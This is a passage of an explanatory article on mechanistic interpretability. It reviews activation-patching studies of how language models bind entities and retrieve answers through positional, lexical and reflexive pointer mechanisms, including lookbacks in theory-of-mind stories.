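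The agreement was strongest in layers 33 to 38, about where the drink's ID begins to appear at the last token. The causal model explains the start of this range better than its end. After layer 38, the answer lookback has not happened yet and the patched vector at "beer" still carries the ID "second drink", so under the causal model alone the swap should keep producing "beer" until about layer 52.

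### An answer that belongs to neither run

The strongest evidence for the intermediate pointer comes from patching the last token alone. Both prompts ask what Carla believes the cup contains. In the original story, Bob fills the bottle with beer and then Carla fills the cup with coffee, so the answer is "coffee". In the counterfactual, Carla first fills the cup with tea and then Bob fills the bottle with water, so the answer is "tea".

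The researchers copied the last token's vector from the counterfactual run into the original run, one layer at a time. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the vector already contained the finished answer. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer" in nearly all of the 80 pairs. "Beer" is the wrong answer to both the original and the counterfactual question, and the word does not appear in the counterfactual prompt.

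The copied vector contains a reference to the *first* drink, and the rest of the original run used this reference to retrieve the first drink in its own story. None of the simpler explanations predicts this result. If the vector had no influence on the retrieval, the answer would have stayed "coffee". If it contained the answer, the model would have said "tea". If it held only the words "Carla" and "cup", the answer would also have stayed "coffee", since both prompts ask about the same person and container. A pointer tied to the word "tea" would have found nothing to match in the original story.

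Damage to the model is also an unlikely explanation. With only two drinks in the story, a damaged model might output "beer" about half the time, but it would not do so almost every time and then switch to "tea" when the patch moved to a later layer. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the model dereferences the pointer between layers 52 and 56. Because the paired stories share a template, this experiment does not separate order of mention from token position. The filler tests by Dai and colleagues are better evidence on that point.

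### From whole vectors to subspaces

Each vector in this model has 8,192 numbers, and patching a whole vector moves everything it contains. To find the part that carries the pointer, Prakash and colleagues trained a mask that selects a small set of directions.

They first collected vectors from 500 samples at the token and layer where full patching worked. Singular value decomposition, a method closely related to principal component analysis, gave them a set of perpendicular directions along which these vectors vary. The mask $m$ has one entry for each direction, between 0 and 1. If $V_m$ contains the directions that the mask keeps, then $W = V_m V_m^{\top}$ projects any vector onto the subspace they span, and the patched vector is

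$$h_{\text{new}} = W h_{\text{counterfactual}} + (I - W)\, h_{\text{original}}.$$

In the toy example, a mask that selects only the two numbers for drinks would replace the last two numbers of the original, (0, 1, 0.018, 0.982), with those of the counterfactual, (1, 0, 0.982, 0.018), giving (0, 1, 0.982, 0.018). The part about Carla stays the same, but the pointer now leads to the first drink.

The researchers trained the mask to make the causal model's predicted answer as likely as possible while keeping few directions. The quantity they minimised was

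$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\text{logit}(\text{predicted answer}) + \lambda \sum_i m_i,$$

where the logit is the model's score for a token before the softmax, and a larger $\lambda$ favours a smaller subspace. Only the mask changed during training, on 80 pairs of stories, and the language model's weights stayed fixed. For the evaluation, on another 80 pairs, the researchers rounded each entry to 0 or 1, so that the mask kept or dropped each direction completely.

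A subspace of 20 dimensions was enough to carry the pointer of the answer lookback, and one of 33 dimensions carried its payload. Both are tiny compared with the full vector, which is the main result. The exact sizes probably depend on the details of the training used to find the subspaces, since Prakash and colleagues reported 9 and 30 dimensions in the first version of the paper. The model itself may not rely on exactly these directions, because they were selected for their effect on the answer.

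The researchers also compared the subspaces with the weights of individual attention heads. The heads whose query matrices read most strongly from the pointer's subspace were in the later layers, as were the heads whose value matrices read most strongly from the payload's subspace. This fits the proposed roles of query and value, but it is a correlation between weights and does not show that these heads perform the lookup.

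### When one character can see the other

Some CausalToM stories add two sentences about who can observe whom. If Carla can observe Bob's actions, she should know what is in his bottle, even though she did not fill it. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 99 per cent of such questions correctly. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model uses a third lookup, the *visibility lookback*, to add the observed character's information to the observer's.

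In one pair, the original says neither character can observe the other. Carla has filled a cup with beer, Bob has filled a bottle with coffee, and the model answers "unknown" when asked what Carla believes the bottle contains. The counterfactual has different drinks and says Carla can observe Bob. Successful patching should make the model answer "coffee", the drink in the original's bottle.

Patching the sentences about visibility had this effect in layers 10 to 23, while patching the question and answer tokens had it only after layer 31. Neither patch worked alone between those ranges, but patching both sets of tokens together worked from layer 10 onwards. The researchers propose that the model creates a *visibility ID* for the relation between the two characters and copies it to both sets of tokens, as an address in the first and a pointer in the second. Patching only one set between layers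 24 and 31 would then change only one copy, so the two would no longer match.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the answer lookback. If the model copied the information directly to the question over several layers, patching either place alone halfway through could also fail, because only part of the information would have moved. Patching both places would then succeed even though the model used no pointer.

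The payload's contents are also unknown. Prakash and colleagues suspect that it contains the ordering ID of the observed character, which the model could use to find what that character did. They blocked the second visibility sentence from attending to the sentence before it, to the part of the story about the second character, or to both. Each block lowered the accuracy of the intervention, even in layers where the characters' IDs should already have been in place. The visibility sentence evidently gathers something important from the earlier text, but the experiments don't show what it is.

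### Other models and other stories

The researchers repeated the experiments with full vectors in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a much smaller model from another family, using 80 samples per experiment. Both models showed the same pattern. The researchers did not train subspace masks for these models because of the compute required.

In longer stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks, the Llama and Qwen models tested could still answer when the story did not mention visibility. Patching in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct again suggested a binding lookback followed by an answer lookback. None of the models consistently solved the longer stories that mentioned visibility, so there was no reliable behaviour to explain in that case.

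They also tried parts of the analysis on BigToM, whose stories are more varied. In one pair, the original answer was "almond milk", the second of two possible states, and the counterfactual answer was "thrilling plot", the first of two in an unrelated story. When they replaced the last token's vector in the original with the one from the counterfactual, the model answered "oat milk", the first state in the original. The replacement had this effect in layers 33 to 51, nearly the same range as in CausalToM, and the payload appeared after layer 59.

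The model used a reference to order in both story datasets, but encoded it in a different subspace at the last token in each. Researchers therefore could not simply use the subspace found on one dataset to read or edit the pointer in the other.

In the conference slides *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues conclude that models appear to solve such tasks with a coherent algorithm rather than by memorisation. The patching results support this for short stories with a fixed structure. Memorised answers could not explain why a vector patched in from a story about tea and water makes the model say "beer". The failures with three characters suggest that the algorithm does not yet give models a general ability to track who knows what.

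### One form, several possible contents

A two-stage lookup also appears in models that process images. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a particular shape. They paired runs with different images and questions so that each kind of information a patch might carry would lead to a different letter.

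They then copied the vector at the colon just before the answer from one run into the other. Copying it at layers up to 20, of the model's 36, almost never changed the answer. From layer 30 on, the model gave the letter from the other run in at least 95 per cent of cases. In layers 23 to 29, it gave a letter that was correct in neither run, the one in its own image at the panel where the other run's answer had been. The vector in these layers again contained a reference that later layers still had to follow.

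In this case the reference was a location in the image. Gandikota and colleagues traced it back to the word in the question that names the shape, where certain heads compare the request with the panels. When they patched in the queries of eight heads from another run, the model searched its own image for the other run's shape in 81 per cent of cases. When they patched the keys of eight heads, it searched for its own shape in the other image's layout in 83 per cent of cases. Patching both moved the complete reference in 95 per cent. The first search therefore matched a shape and returned a location that a second search could use.

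"Lookback" refers to any retrieval in which attention matches a pointer to an address and brings back what is stored there, whatever the pointer contains. In the stories about Bob and Carla, the pointer contained an order of mention, but the name "Carla" could play the same role if the model copied it to "coffee" and matched it with the name in the question. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore treat lookback as an "algorithmic motif" and ask what its pointers contain.

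A lookback for "Who loves pie?" could use a pointer to the second clause, to the word "pie" or to "Ann" itself. All three give the answer "Ann" when nobody interferes with the model.

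## Retrieval by the queried word and by a pointer to the answer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, in *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, report that models' accuracy stays above 98 per cent as the number of groups in the prompt grows, while the models rely less on position. Retrieval by order of mention works poorly in the middle of a long list, so a model that relied on it alone should make more mistakes as the list grows. The models must therefore also use something other than position to find the answer.

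Gur-Arieh and colleagues identify two other mechanisms. In the *lexical mechanism*, the last token holds the query entity, which attention uses to find the entity paired with it. In the *reflexive mechanism*, an earlier lookup supplies the last token with a pointer to the target entity.

### Two more causal models

Like the positional mechanism, each of these has a causal model with a single intermediate variable. If $q$ is the query entity and $t$ is the target entity, the lexical model is

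$$L := q, \qquad \text{answer} := \text{the member of the group containing } L \text{ in the role asked for,}$$

and the reflexive model is

$$R := t, \qquad \text{answer} := R \ \text{ if } R \text{ occurs in the prompt.}$$

If the entity does not occur in the prompt, the pointer has nothing to find, and the reflexive model predicts no answer.

In the reflexive definition, $R$ records only which entity the pointer refers to, so the definition isn't circular even though the value of $R$ is already the answer. The model still has to turn a pointer to "Ann" into the word "Ann" in a form it can output, just as a reader with a page number still has to look up the text on that page. The definition also doesn't explain how the pointer came to refer to the right entity, which is the step that takes most of the work.

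For the prompt "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", the three mechanisms compare as follows.

| Mechanism | Last token holds, for "What does Ann love?" | Last token holds, for "Who loves pie?" | What attention looks for in the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | "second clause" | "second clause" | an entity tagged as second |
| Lexical | "Ann" | "pie" | an entity that carries a copy of the queried word |
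| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | a pointer to "Ann" | the entity itself |

In the positional and lexical rows, the final search depends on how the prompt groups its entities, because the target has to carry either a tag for its clause or a copy of its partner. In the reflexive row, an earlier step has already used the grouping, so the final search only has to find "Ann", regardless of her position in the prompt or what she loves. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) calls the lexical and reflexive mechanisms "semantic" because both retrieve by what an entity is rather than where it appears.

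### From the question's "Ann" to "pie"

The following is a simplified account of what the vectors at the four entity tokens could hold once the model has processed the statement. It leaves out the tags for order.

| Token | Its own identity | Reference copied from earlier in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Pete | Pete | none |
| jam | jam | Pete |
| Ann | Ann | none |
| pie | pie | Ann |

The lexical route answers "What does Ann love?" using the last row. While the model processes the statement, attention copies Ann's identity forward to "pie". Later, another head copies "Ann" from the question to the last token. A head in a later layer then searches the third column for "Ann", finds it at "pie", and copies the word "pie" from the second column. In lookback terms, the question's "Ann" supplies the pointer, the copy of "Ann" at "pie" is the address, and the word "pie" is the payload.

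The search has to ignore the second column, or it would match "Ann" in the statement and return the name in the question. A head can ignore that column if the model stores copied references in different directions from a token's own identity, because the query and key matrices can then read one without the other.

Enouen and Galhotra found direct evidence of such copies. They gave small models, with 665 million parameters, prompts that list 20 objects in 20 boxes, in the form "the toy is in Box B". They trained linear probes on the vector at each box's letter. The probes identified the object in that box, out of 82 possible objects, about 99 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for guessing. They shuffled the objects across positions between prompts, so a box's place in the list did not predict its object. The vector at the later entity therefore contains the identity of the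 earlier one.

A restoration experiment can show that attention uses this copy, which a probe cannot. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, studied texts in which "Oslo" follows "Anna", so that a model can continue a later "Anna" with "Oslo". They disrupted the step that carries "Anna" to the position of "Oslo", then restored only the key at "Oslo" in the attention layer that runs the search. In Qwen3.5-4B, a model that mixes ordinary attention with recurrent layers, the disruption reduced the lead of the correct word over its rival by 1.44 logits, and restoring the key recovered 1.42 of them. In six other settings, with smaller models, the recovery ranged from 83 to about 100 per cent. Restoring the value at "Oslo", the query, or keys at other positions recovered much less. The identity of "Anna" thus serves as an address at "Oslo", because it is part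 of what attention matches on.

These texts are simpler than a question about Ann and pie in two ways. First, the search starts at the repeated "Anna" itself, as with an induction head, while a question requires one more step to bring "Ann" to the last token. Second, "Anna" comes directly before "Oslo", while the word directly before "pie" is "loves", which also comes before "jam". Cheng and colleagues examined this second complication with "Anna chose Oslo and Ben chose Rome", where a key built only from the preceding word would match both cities equally well. They found that words from further back determine which city matches, and that they do so through the same key.

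### Why the same search cannot find "Ann"

For "Who loves pie?", the last token would hold "pie" and search the third column for it. No row contains it, because the left-to-right restriction keeps "pie" out of the vector at "Ann".

Suppose, as in the earlier toy example, that a match gives a scaled score of 4 and a mismatch gives 0. Both "Pete" and "Ann" score 0, and leaving out all other tokens, each receives

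$$\frac{e^0}{e^0 + e^0} = 0.5$$

of the attention. With 20 people in the prompt, each would receive 5 per cent. Training cannot repair this, since a head might learn to favour "Ann" over "Pete", but never because of the pie.

The reference to Ann is at the first "pie", so the model has to fetch it from there before it can search for "Ann".

"Ann" in the statement also cannot hold a reference to "pie", which comes later, so in "What does Ann love?" the question's "Ann" cannot pick up a pointer to the answer from its earlier mention. When the target comes last in its group, the lexical route is open and this form of the reflexive route is closed, and the reverse is true when the target comes first. Both routes can be open in a group of three. For "Mary performed pop music on the guitar", a question about the music names both Mary and the guitar. "Pop" can carry a copy of "Mary" for the lexical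 route, and "guitar" can carry a reference to "pop" for the reflexive route.

By this argument, word order alone should determine which mechanism a model uses. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the last token, the answers matched this prediction. Beyond the effect of position, models used the reflexive mechanism for targets at the start of a group, mostly the lexical mechanism for targets at the end, and both for targets in the middle. Enouen and Galhotra repeated the analysis on 22 models from eight families and also found that reflexive retrieval outweighs lexical retrieval when the target comes first, and the reverse when it comes last. Results from their small models fit the same pattern. The prompts put each box after its object and asked for the box. After patching, reflexive retrieval explained only 1 to 2 per cent of the answers, compared with 47 to 72 per cent for lexical retrieval.

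This agreement is substantial evidence because the prediction follows from the architecture, not from any earlier result about binding. The prediction also explains why studies that queried only the last entity in a group were unlikely to detect a reflexive pointer.

### Out from "Ann" and back again

The reflexive route to answering "Who loves pie?" has four steps. The numbers are token positions in the prompt "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", where the question mark is the last token.

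1. While the model processes the statement, attention copies a reference to "Ann" (5) onto the first "pie" (7).
2. In the question, the second "pie" (11) attends to the first. It can find it because the two are the same word, and it picks up the reference stored there.
3. The last token (12) attends to the question's "pie" and receives the reference in turn.
4. A head in a later layer uses the reference as a pointer, finds "Ann" at position 5, and copies her name to the last token.

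The second and fourth steps are lookups, in which attention has to select one of several candidate tokens by matching. As in the stories about Bob and Carla, the payload of the first lookup is the pointer of the second, but in those stories the final pointer was an order of mention. Here the pointer starts at "Ann", passes forward through both mentions of "pie", and leads back to "Ann", which is why Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it reflexive. The final match needs no tag for order and no copy of a partner, because the pointer can match something about "Ann" itself.

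In the simplified table, both routes use the copy of "Ann" at "pie". That copy serves as an address when the question names Ann and as a payload when the question names pie. It is less clear whether a real model makes one copy for both purposes or two copies in separate subspaces. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* describes lexical and reflexive information as two kinds of tag, which would suit separate copies.

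The fourth step is also needed, because the last token at first holds only a pointer. If the first "pie" held the word "Ann" ready for output, the first three steps would be enough, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues rule this out with counterfactual prompts whose answers do not occur in the original prompt.

Work on a simpler task gives some independent support to the idea that a later token can help attention find an earlier one without holding its content. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to repeat names, using 100 names and five prompt templates. One prompt, for example, introduces a friend called Einstein and then asks for the friend's name. In one experiment, they stopped the other tokens in the prompt, except the last, from attending to the name. Almost half the time, the model then gave a different name for the same person,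 such as "George" for "Orwell".

In two of the templates, the model often gave a wrong name or none. The last token's attention to the correct name had fallen sharply in the late layers, and when the researchers restored that attention to its former strength, almost all the answers again referred to the right person. So the tokens after the name had gathered something from it that later attention needed to find the name. Two layers were enough for this, since exact copying improved substantially in both templates when the researchers let the other tokens attend to the name only in layers 5 and 6.

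These tokens mostly gathered information other than the name itself. He and colleagues found that other tokens stored enough information to reproduce a name only when they were closely and correctly associated with it, as "a physicist" is with "Einstein". We would expect this if later tokens hold references. However, the study did not follow a reference through a queried word, so its results are consistent with the reflexive mechanism but do not test it.

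### Tracing the pointer through gemma-2-2b-it

Gur-Arieh and colleagues traced both routes in gemma-2-2b-it, using the task about objects in boxes. In "The toy is in box B", the object comes first, so asking which box the toy is in resembles "What does Ann love?", and asking what is in box B resembles "Who loves pie?".

They ran three interchange interventions on the entity tokens in the statements, one for each mechanism, and measured in which layers each intervention changed the answer as predicted. In the running example, the reflexive intervention replaces the vector at the first "pie" with one from a prompt in which Pete loves pie. The new vector holds a reference to Pete. The question's "pie" should pick up this reference, and the answer should change from "Ann" to "Pete". The swap can only work in layers after the reference has reached the first "pie" and before the question's "pie"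 has retrieved it.

The reflexive swap worked in layers 6 to 12, and the positional and lexical swaps worked in layers 12 to 19, all with almost the same interchange intervention accuracy as patching the last token. This difference in timing is expected given the two routes. In the lexical route, the last token uses the address at the target when it retrieves the answer, so a swap can still change the result quite late. In the reflexive route, the question's query token must first receive the reference and pass it on, and after that it is too late to change the result by changing the original copy.

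In layers 11 to 16, the last token depends on the query token whichever entity the question asks for. The knockouts described earlier suggested that some of the information also arrives through the token after the query token. To check whether this neighbouring token had its own source of information, the researchers blocked both it and the last token from attending to the query token. Accuracy fell from 98 to 6 per cent, so the neighbouring token had evidently relayed information from the query token.

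Both routes predict this result, since the last token has to get either the queried word or the pointer from the query token. But only the reflexive route requires the query token to first attend to its earlier mention in the statements. In the lexical route, the pointer is the queried word itself, so the query token needs nothing from the statements. To tell the routes apart, the researchers blocked the query token in the question from attending to tokens in the statements.

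| Target's place in its group | What the question's query token could not attend to | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First (reflexive route) | its own earlier mention and the token after it, in layers 8–12 | 6% |
| First (reflexive route) | the other entity in the queried group | no effect |
| Last (lexical route) | the correct answer, in all layers | 86% |
| Last (lexical route) | all entities in the statements, in all layers | 90% |

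This contrast is the best evidence for an earlier lookup. When the target comes first, blocking attention between the two mentions of the same word in five layers is enough to destroy the model's performance, even though the last token can still attend to everything in the statements, including the target. The query token does not need to attend to the target, as the second row shows. That agrees with the word-order argument, since nothing at "Ann" would link her to the question's "pie". When the target comes last, the model still answers nine out of ten questions correctly even if the query token cannot attend to any entity in the statements.

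The layer ranges also follow the order that the reflexive route requires. The reference is available at the first mention in layers 6 to 12, the query token reads it in layers 8 to 12, and the last token reads the query token in layers 11 to 16. The last token then holds the information for the final retrieval in layers 16 to 18. These ranges come from separate experiments and overlap, so they give only a rough sequence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues likewise conclude from the timing that reflexive information appears earlier because its route includes an additional retrieval stage.

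The 90 per cent in the lexical case is harder to interpret than the 6 per cent in the reflexive case. In the reflexive test, the researchers blocked a neighbouring token as well as the earlier mention, but they describe blocking only the entities in the lexical test. Some information could therefore have reached the query token through the neighbours, which were able to relay it elsewhere in the same model. Oddly, blocking the correct answer alone did slightly more harm than blocking every entity, so gaps of a few points between these figures probably mean little. These caveats do not come close to explaining the difference between 90 and 6 per cent.

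The knockouts do not show what the query token collects from its earlier mention. The positional mechanism also needs a lookup there, because the word "pie" in the question carries no information about which clause mentioned pie earlier. Blocking the connection between the two mentions would cut off the clause number as well as any pointer to "Ann". The low accuracy therefore shows that an earlier lookup takes place, but not that it returns a reflexive pointer. The swaps are more direct evidence for the pointer. To distinguish the pointer from the clause number at the last token, researchers need pairs of prompts in which the two lead to different answers.

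## The patching experiment that separates the three mechanisms

Suppose we give a model the prompt "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms all lead to "tea", so we can't tell from a correct answer which one the model used. Wrong answers might be more informative, but the models make too few mistakes to study.

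Some tasks are easier to study because the rival explanations already predict different answers. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses texts that refer to a technician as "they", then to a customer as "she", and then leave a blank for the technician's pronoun. A model that links the technician to the stated pronoun should choose "they". One that repeats the latest pronoun should choose "she", and one that follows a stereotype about technicians should choose "he". For Tim and his tea, the explanations predict the same answer, so researchers have to intervene inside the network to make the predictions differ.

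### One swap, four possible answers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues paired the prompt about Tim with a counterfactual that contains the same names and foods in different combinations: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" The correct answer is "pie". Ann was in the first clause of the original prompt and pie was in the third, but here both are in the second.

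The researchers ran the model on both prompts and copied the last token's vector from the counterfactual run into the original run, after one chosen layer. All the earlier tokens kept their original vectors, so any information that attention then retrieved using the copied vector had to come from the original four clauses.

| What the copied vector holds | What it leads to in the original prompt | Answer |
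|---|---|---|
| "second clause" (positional) | the food in the second clause, which is Joe's | jam |
| "Ann" (lexical) | the food in Ann's clause | ale |
| a pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | "pie", in the third clause | pie |
| nothing that affects retrieval | the food that the original question asks for | tea |

In general, let $G_1, \dots, G_n$ be the groups in the original prompt and $G'_1, \dots, G'_n$ those in the counterfactual, and let $q'$ and $t'$ be the counterfactual's query and target entities. The three mechanisms lead to the groups with the numbers

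$$i_P = \text{the } i \text{ with } q' \in G'_i, \qquad i_L = \text{the } i \text{ with } q' \in G_i, \qquad i_R = \text{the } i \text{ with } t' \in G_i,$$

and the predicted answer in each case is the member of that *original* group in the role asked for. In the example, these numbers are 2, 1 and 3, and the original question is about group 4. The researchers built their pairs so that the three numbers always differed from one another, but each could take any value from 1 to $n$.

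The same two lists can also be used with the question reversed. Suppose the original question is "Who loves tea?" and the counterfactual question is "Who loves pie?", whose answer is "Ann". After the swap, the positional mechanism predicts "Joe", the lexical mechanism "Pete", and the reflexive mechanism "Ann", while an ineffective swap would leave the answer as "Tim". The reversed question is useful because the argument from word order predicts a reflexive pointer mainly when the target comes first in its group, as it does here.

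Prakash and colleagues' swap between stories about Carla's cup could reveal only a pointer based on order, because the two questions were the same and the stories had no drinks in common. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the same entities in both prompts, so every kind of pointer has a target, and each kind has a different one.

### Which layer to patch

If researchers copy the vector too early, it does not yet contain the information for the lookup, and the original run can still supply its own. If they copy it too late, it already contains the word "pie", and the model will answer "pie" however it found the word.

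For each model, Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore chose the last layer at which the swap does not carry over the retrieved answer, and used that layer for all tasks. The layer differs between models and is layer 18 in gemma-2-2b-it. When the swap was made at this layer, the model gave the counterfactual answer no more often than chance. When it was made one or two layers later, the model gave that answer in most cases.

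The researchers showed this change with questions in which the target came last in its group, because a reflexive pointer should be rare there. A reflexive pointer also makes the model give the counterfactual answer, so if the target came first, many such answers at a given layer could mean either that the model had finished retrieval or that it was using the pointer. With the target last, a sudden rise in counterfactual answers is a good sign that the model has completed the lookup.

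Trinley and colleagues used a related rule for their largest models (32 to 72 billion parameters) because searching all the layers would have taken too much computation. They patched the last layer at which the original pronoun still dominated after the swap, just before the model's answer became fixed.

### Reliable at the ends of the list, vague in the middle

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 families, ranging from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. All nine answered questions about objects in boxes and about musicians at a festival. Two of them, gemma-2-2b-it and qwen2.5-7b-it, also did the other eight tasks. The longest lists had 20 groups, so a random choice among them would match any one mechanism's prediction 5 per cent of the time.

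In gemma-2-2b-it, with 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated when the copied vector came from a question about the first or last group. For example, when the counterfactual asked about the first group, the model usually answered the original question with the entity from the first group in the original prompt. When it asked about a group in the middle of the list, only about 20 per cent of the answers matched the positional prediction.

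Many of the other answers in the middle did not match any of the three predictions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these answers "mixed" and found that they cluster around the positional prediction, becoming rarer with distance. When the copied vector refers to the tenth group, the model may well answer with the entity from the ninth or eleventh. The 20 per cent figure counts only exact matches, so it understates how much the answers depend on order. The model seems to locate the group only approximately. The errors in the earlier study with seven boxes were of the same kind.

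The lexical and reflexive mechanisms are more precise than the positional one. When the researchers averaged the model's scores for all 20 candidates over many prompts, the lexical and reflexive mechanisms produced narrow peaks at single groups. The positional mechanism produced a broad peak around groups in the middle of the list and a narrow one near the ends.

The U must come from the place that the copied vector refers to, not from the place of the group in the original question. In the box task, gemma-2-2b-it relied on the positional mechanism about equally wherever the original question's group stood, except for dips at the first and last places. The design accounts for these dips because the original and counterfactual questions are never about the same place. When the original question is about the first or last group, the copied vector never refers to that group, so the average leaves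 out one of the places where the positional mechanism works best.

Of the other two mechanisms, reflexive retrieval mattered most for targets at the start of a group and lexical retrieval for those at the end. Both models that did all ten tasks showed this pattern in every task, including those with descriptions of laboratory experiments and entries in a Python dictionary. All nine models also showed the dependence on list position. In the Qwen family, the positional mechanism was more effective in larger models.

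To see when the weakness in the middle begins, the researchers repeated the experiment with every list length from 3 to 20 in gemma-2-2b-it and qwen2.5-7b-it. The positional mechanism remained effective at both ends, but its effect on the middle groups declined as the list grew. The earlier studies were therefore right about their own prompts, because with only two or three groups, order of mention was a reliable guide to nearly every group.

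The same models answer almost every question correctly even though the positional mechanism is imprecise. In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same entity, and the swap is what makes them conflict. A test of agreement in gemma-2-2b-it used pairs in which the positional prediction coincided with the reflexive one, for targets at the start of a group, or with the lexical one, for targets at the end. The model then consistently answered with the entity that the two mechanisms had in common. The positional mechanism's imprecision in the middle of the list therefore does little harm when a second mechanism precisely identifies one group in that area.

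### Length, wording and the record of order

A list of 20 groups is also longer than a list of three, so the results might reflect the number of tokens. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences without any entities to the shorter prompts until each was as long as a prompt with 20 groups. Padded prompts with few groups still gave results typical of few groups, with only slight shifts. The number of groups to keep apart therefore matters more than the length of the text, at least up to the length of these lists.

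Language models tend to use information from the beginning and end of a long text better than information from the middle, an effect researchers call "lost in the middle". In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) found a U-shaped bias of this kind in untrained Qwen2 and GPT-2 networks, and derived it mathematically from the left-to-right restriction and the residual connections. Such a bias may contribute to the U in the results for long lists, but it concerns a token's place in the text, so it would not by itself explain why a text of fixed length becomes harder to search by order when it contains more groups.

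The basic prompts also repeat one sentence pattern for every group, which might lead a model to count repetitions. The researchers wrote 12 phrasings for each of the box and music tasks and chose one at random for every group, so that one object "is stored in" a box and the next "ended up in" another. Both gemma-2-2b-it and qwen2.5-7b-it mixed the three mechanisms as before. However, the test changes only the wording of each fact, so the prompts are still lists of similar facts.

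The positional mechanism could fail in the middle because the model records order imprecisely, or because it searches a precise record badly. The linear probes described earlier test the record itself. They separated the middle groups poorly, since those groups' vectors overlap, and did worse as the lists grew from 5 to 20 groups.

This supports the idea that the record is imprecise, and the overlap would explain why the model confuses neighbouring groups rather than distant ones. A linear probe can only find information that a weighted sum can extract, so it could have missed a more complicated code for order. But attention also compares vectors through linear maps and a dot product, so the heads are less likely to be able to use such a code easily.

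### Could the "pointer" be the answer itself?

Two of the predicted answers in the main experiment, "jam" and "ale", are wrong for both the original and the counterfactual question. If the model gives either of them after the swap, it must have used the copied vector to look something up in the original prompt. Gandikota and colleagues used the same logic in their experiments with images.

The reflexive prediction, "pie", is harder to interpret because it is also the correct answer to the counterfactual question. The model would therefore give it if the copied vector already contained the answer. Patching just before the answer appears makes this less likely, but the researchers chose that layer using targets at the end of a group. When the target comes first, the model might retrieve the answer a little earlier, and the apparent reflexive mechanism would then be ordinary retrieval that had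 already finished. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge this problem and ran further tests on gemma-2-2b-it to resolve it.

The first test changed the counterfactual prompt so that its answer did not occur in the original prompt. In the paper's example, Ann now loves cod, which the original never mentions. If the copied vector contains the finished answer, the model should answer "cod". If it contains a pointer to "cod", the pointer has no target in the original prompt, so the model should give some other answer.

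The researchers ran this test with targets at the start of their group, where the reflexive mechanism matters most. For "Who loves pie?", the equivalent would be a counterfactual in which Max loves pie and an original that doesn't mention Max. At layer 18, the model did not give the absent answer, although it had often given the counterfactual answer when that entity was present in the original. The copied vector therefore did not contain an answer that the model could output directly.

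This result could also occur if the copied vector contains "Max" but some later process prevents the model from answering with a name that is not in the prompt. To test this, the researchers repeated the swap one layer later, when the model has already retrieved its answer. This time the model answered with the absent name, which shows that no later process was blocking such answers.

In another test, the researchers returned to the usual pairs, in which the counterfactual answer occurs in the original prompt. They copied the vector as before, but blocked the last token from attending to that answer. The model would need this connection only if the vector held a pointer rather than the finished answer. The block prevented the model from retrieving the counterfactual answer when they swapped the vector at layer 18, but had no effect at layer 19, where the model still gave that answer.

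This knockout complements the test with the absent answer. The knockout uses a word that is present in the prompt, so its result cannot come from a bias against new words. Damage from the knockout cannot explain the result of the other test, which leaves every attention connection intact.

| | Answer present in the original prompt | Answer absent from the original prompt | Answer present, but attention to it blocked |
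|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction if the vector holds the finished answer | counterfactual answer | counterfactual answer | counterfactual answer |
| Prediction if the vector holds a pointer | counterfactual answer | a different answer | a different answer |
| Result at layer 18 | often the counterfactual answer | a different answer | a different answer |
| Result one layer later | counterfactual answer | counterfactual answer | counterfactual answer |

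The researchers also tested the lexical pointer by giving the counterfactual a query entity that the original prompt lacked. Without a match for the lexical or reflexive pointer, the model relied on order of mention, and its answers again scattered around the correct position in the list. Competition from the two more precise mechanisms cannot fully explain the weak results for the middle groups in the main experiment, because the positional mechanism remained imprecise when the other two had nothing to retrieve.

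### An unfinished answer

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that the last token holds a direct pointer to the answer. Their tests are convincing evidence that the model must attend to the answer's earlier mention before it can output it, but they do not fully determine what the last token's vector contains before that step.

Suppose the vector at layer 18 contains a version of "Ann" that is too faint or incomplete to become the answer on its own, and that attending to "Ann" in the statement strengthens this version. Nothing would strengthen it if the name were absent from the statement or if the last token could not attend to the name. One layer later, the strengthening would already have happened. This account predicts the same results as a pointer in all three tests.

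The swap one layer later also does not rule out a process in layer 19 that only completes answers found in the prompt. That swap replaces the last token's vector after layer 19 has acted, so it would bypass such a process. But the process would itself have to search the prompt for the word, so even this alternative includes a lookup.

The two accounts overlap, because a pointer that finds "Ann" by matching something about Ann must contain some information about her. It is still unclear whether the lookup supplies the word or only reinforces one that was already partly present.

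To look for an unfinished answer, one could compare the model's scores after the swap for "Max", which appears only in the counterfactual prompt, and for a name that appears in neither prompt. The published results show which answers the model gave, so they could miss a small increase in the score for "Max". An increase would suggest that the vector contains part of the word, although a pointer that describes Max might also raise the score slightly.

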